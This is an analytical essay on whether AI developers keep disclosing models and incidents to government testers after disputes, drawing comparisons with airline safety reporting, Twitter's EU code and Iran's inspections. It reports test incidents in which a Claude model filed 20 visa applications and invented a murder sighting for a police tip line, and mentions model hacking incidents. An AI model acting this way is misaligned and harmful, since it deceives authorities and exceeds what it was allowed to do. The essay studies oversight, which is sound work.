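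Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The Decoder reports that the request to stagger the rollout grew out of talks with two White House offices, but that Lutnick phoned Altman after OpenAI had shared its plan with senior officials and warned him against going ahead without approval from more agencies. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). DW reported in July that the public launch would go ahead.

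The two cases suggest that officials were reacting partly to what the models could do, not only to which company had built them. They still treated OpenAI, which negotiated before its launch, more gently than Anthropic, which had to withdraw a product customers were already using. Showing officials a model early may help a developer avoid a sudden ban, but it also gives officials time to ask for a delay.

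Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the officially voluntary path in Trump's June order.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications, and it contacted the Super Intelligence Force the next day. Emil Michael, Amodei's opponent in the contract dispute, helps to lead that task force and is to build its reporting system. This would have been a natural time for Anthropic to stop volunteering bad news about itself to people it distrusted.

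A second incident had less to do with the federal government. During a test on 18 July, a Claude model came across a police web page for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It made up a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before homicide investigators saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, nine days later and 81 days after the model sent it.

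Most of the cases came from a review of transcripts that Anthropic began in July. The police would probably never have noticed the tip on their own. Anthropic was reasonably quick once it knew, at least compared with OpenAI, which waited 29 days or more over Medicare. But Anthropic took more than two months to find the tip in its review.

The task force's leaders rebuked Anthropic in a statement for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and demanded full transparency to the public and help for anyone harmed. It was reasonable to ask for repairs, but "fraudulent" usually implies an intention to deceive, and the company had come forward itself. Other developers have probably noticed that the leaders gave it no public credit for doing so.

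Later that month, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to its being "disproportionately or selectively targeted by particular governmental bodies", according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. It listed investigations, licensing restrictions and action against employees' visas as possible consequences. Lawyers include every risk they can think of in these filings, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* points out that the warning isn't evidence that officials have done any of this. Still, the filing shows that Anthropic considered some government bodies potentially hostile while it was still reporting to the government.

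### How much continued

Only part of the stricter test can be applied to Anthropic from public information:

| | After the designation, March to early June | After the suspension, from 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Same channel? | Yes. It renegotiated its CAISI agreement and tested Fable 5 with the government | Yes. CAISI tested the new safeguards, and Anthropic also reported incidents to the task force |
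| Same content? | Unknown, because the terms are secret | Anthropic promised more, but nobody outside has checked what it delivered |
| Same lead time? | "Weeks" of testing before the Fable 5 launch, with no published dates for earlier models | Anthropic promised earlier access, but the handover dates are secret |

The channel clearly survived. I don't think anyone outside can say with confidence that the content or lead time did.

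The clearest known reduction in disclosure came when Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic regarded UK AISI as hostile. American pressure may have caused the gap, since Lutnick's June order had covered all foreigners and Anthropic was still working with Washington that summer to restore access for its partners abroad. UK AISI's accident with Mythos 5 in July might also have made the company more cautious. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI has given a reason.

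### Why Anthropic may have kept disclosing

The simplest explanation is that CAISI wasn't the hostile body. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, while CAISI had worked with it since 2024 and employed people who could help improve its safeguards. This explanation fits events up to May quite well, even allowing for Burns's removal, but it fits June badly. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, had just taken Anthropic's best models off the market, and the company responded by promising Commerce more.

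Anthropic also had commercial reasons to stay close to the government. While the Pentagon was banning its products, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell were urging large banks to test their defences with Mythos. According to Outlook Business, JPMorgan Chase was already an official partner, and several other banks were reportedly trying the model. Few companies get such an endorsement, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. A briefing on how well Mythos can hack is both a safety disclosure and an advertisement. The wish to sell the model can't easily explain why Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip, but the coming share sale might, because investors could sue if the company hid bad news from them.

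Developers may also fear harsher treatment. In the reporting condition, hostility raises the loss they expect from disclosing. If the hostile government has other powers, it also raises the loss they expect from refusing, which can push them toward disclosure instead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure brings a developer $2 million worth of help. The developer used to expect to lose $1 million by disclosing, but now that it sees the government as hostile, it expects to lose $10 million. On those figures alone, it stops disclosing. But if withholding a model carries a 20% chance of a ban costing $100 million, refusal has an expected cost of $20 million, so the developer hands the model over. For an incident inside the company, officials have perhaps a 5% chance of finding out. Even if they would respond with the same ban, silence has an expected cost of only $5 million. The help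 and the avoided penalty are together worth $7 million, less than the $10 million expected loss from disclosing, so the developer doesn't report the incident.

| What the developer could withhold | Value of help | Expected cost of withholding | Expected loss from disclosing | Does it disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model | $2m | $20m | $10m | Yes |
| A hidden incident | $2m | $5m | $10m | No |

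A developer that fears the overseer can therefore keep making the disclosures whose absence officials would notice, while making fewer of the ones they don't know to expect. The relationship would look healthy from outside because officials would still receive every new model on time.

The last explanation is that Anthropic thinks it has, as Clark put it, a duty to inform the government. Its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms shows that it will sometimes make sacrifices for a principle. Amodei has cited that refusal and the decision to delay Mythos in reply to critics who doubt the company's motives. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi agrees that these decisions required sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

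The principle in the Pentagon dispute concerned weapons and surveillance, though, and a company could hold it firmly while being secretive about its own accidents. One of Amodei's critics, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. A developer can sincerely believe it should report an incident and still describe it too favorably.

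### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations predict that Anthropic would keep sending models to CAISI, so the fact that it did is little help in choosing between them, but their other predictions differ.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI was not hostile | Less disclosure once Commerce turned against the company | Anthropic promised more |
| Customers and standing | Openness about abilities, slowness about embarrassments | It briefed officials on Mythos early, but also reported incidents within about two weeks of finding them |
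| Fear of harsher treatment | More access after a threat, less once the threat fades | The new promises came with the end of the controls, and the threat has not faded |
| A sense of duty | Frank reports even to bodies that can't reward or punish | It told Philadelphia police about a tip they had not seen, but did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before release |

I find fear the most convincing explanation for the change in June, because of the timing and Lutnick's letter. It explains the Philadelphia report less well, since few people would have connected Anthropic to a message in a spam folder. A sense of duty explains that report, but so does worry, after a summer of scandals about AI agents, that an employee would leak the incident.

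The most useful evidence on this question would be a list of when Anthropic handed each model to CAISI and UK AISI, in what form, and how long before launch. Comparing the entries for models from before February with later ones would show whether the dispute had reduced the testers' time or access. The old and new CAISI agreements would show whether Anthropic had narrowed the terms. Anthropic's internal records would show how many incidents it had found by October and what its lawyers said about reporting them. None of these records are public, but Anthropic's lawsuit has already made the emails between Amodei and Michael public, so a court might release more.

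A change in circumstances could also settle whether Anthropic acts mainly from fear or from duty. If a future administration gave up export controls on AI models and Anthropic then cut its testing periods, fear would look like the main reason it had kept them up. If Anthropic kept volunteering embarrassing incidents to officials who could do nothing to it, the case for duty would be much stronger.

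### When trust broke in other fields

Other voluntary arrangements have ended or paused after the disclosing side lost trust in the people it reported to, or in someone close to them.

Many American airlines run Aviation Safety Action Programs, through which staff report their own mistakes. At each airline, a committee from management, the union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the reports, and the airline agrees to limit how it disciplines staff over them. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in October 2008, after management and the union failed to agree on renewal terms. The union wanted firmer protection against discipline by the company. The pilots' programmes at Delta and Comair had also stopped. The pilots distrusted their employers rather than the FAA, which wanted the programmes back.

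Pilots could still report to NASA on their own, and the law still required airlines to notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents. The programmes later resumed under new agreements.

Twitter's case is closer to that of AI developers because Twitter is a company. It signed the EU's voluntary code against disinformation in 2018 and a stronger version in 2022, under which platforms reported regularly on what they were doing. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. In February 2023 the European Commission criticised Twitter's first report under the stronger code for containing too little data, and in May Twitter left the code. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, wrote, "You can run but you can't hide," and pointed out that Twitter's legal obligations remained.

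Musk gave no detailed public reason for leaving the voluntary scheme, so hostility to the Commission is only one possible cause. He had also cut most of the staff, and reports cost money. Twitter's reports contained less before it left, so an overseer that waits for a formal exit may miss the earlier decline in disclosure. From August 2023 the Digital Services Act, a binding EU law, required the company (by then called X) to assess its risks and submit to outside audits. The Commission fined X €120 million under that law in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to data. X has not rejoined the voluntary scheme.

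Iran has twice stopped voluntary nuclear inspection measures, first in 2006. In late 2003 it had agreed to act as if it had ratified the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. In February 2006 the agency's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, and Iran withdrew the extra access within days. This is the clearest case of a discloser stopping because the recipient referred it to an enforcer. Routine inspections of declared nuclear material continued because a separate binding agreement required them. Iran resumed the voluntary measures only in January 2016, under a deal that lifted many of the sanctions against it.

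Iran stopped them again in February 2021, though this time the agency had done little to provoke it. The United States had abandoned the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the halt. Some of the agency's cameras kept recording, but Iran kept the footage, and in 2022 it removed many of the cameras. The agency concluded that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made during that period. A developer that stopped disclosing after a quarrel and later resumed might leave its overseer with a similar gap, particularly if it had deleted its agents' logs.

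| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What the law still required | Did it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines, late 2000s | Disputes over discipline by the employer | Pilots' reports through airline programmes | Notice of accidents and serious incidents | Yes, under new agreements |
| Twitter, 2023 | Unclear; it followed criticism by the Commission and a change of owner | Reports under the voluntary code | Risk assessments and audits, from August 2023 | No |
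| Iran, 2006 | The IAEA board reported it to the Security Council | Extra information and inspections | Inspections of declared material | Yes, in 2016 |
| Iran, 2021 | US sanctions and an assassination | Extra inspections and, later, cameras | Inspections of declared material | Not by the end of 2025 |

These cases are imperfect guides to how AI developers would behave. Iran is a state with military secrets and armed enemies, and no agency could take away its customers. The airline disputes concerned employees who feared for their jobs, while their companies mostly wanted to keep receiving reports. Twitter's reports were about other people's posts, not the safety of a product it had built.

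Legal duties mostly outlasted the voluntary arrangements. In July 2025, however, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended all cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, including inspections that its binding agreement required. Legal duties are much easier to enforce against a developer than against a state. If Anthropic stopped volunteering information to the federal government, it would still have to give California the reports that SB 53 requires.

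Iran had less to gain from cooperating than Anthropic did. By 2021 Iran was under American sanctions whether or not it admitted inspectors, so it gave up little by shutting them out. Lutnick lifted his restrictions on Anthropic within three weeks, after it had fixed the reported problem and promised more access. A company has much more reason to keep disclosing when cooperation can end the penalty. The Pentagon's designation was closer to the sanctions on Iran, since talking to CAISI did nothing to remove it. Anthropic kept disclosing anyway, though it still had a large American business to protect.

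### Refusing a private evaluator

Refusing a private evaluator is safer for a developer than refusing a government, which has other agencies that could restrict the developer's products. Even so, no frontier developer appears to have publicly refused a private evaluator on the grounds that it was hostile.

Mistral is the closest example of a developer that sees an overseer as hostile, but it criticised the method of the Future of Life Institute's index, not the institute's motives. xAI has not publicly explained why it stopped answering the institute's survey. Either company may privately regard the institute, a campaigning organisation, as an opponent, but a survey could also go unanswered because the legal department is busy.

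The lack of open refusals isn't very reassuring. A company can ignore a survey without giving a reason, and accusing the organisation behind it of hostility would only draw attention to the refusal. Evaluators may also feel pressure to avoid giving offence, as the METR and Redwood researchers admitted they did at OpenAI. If others feel it too, developers will seldom need to turn an evaluator away for being hostile.
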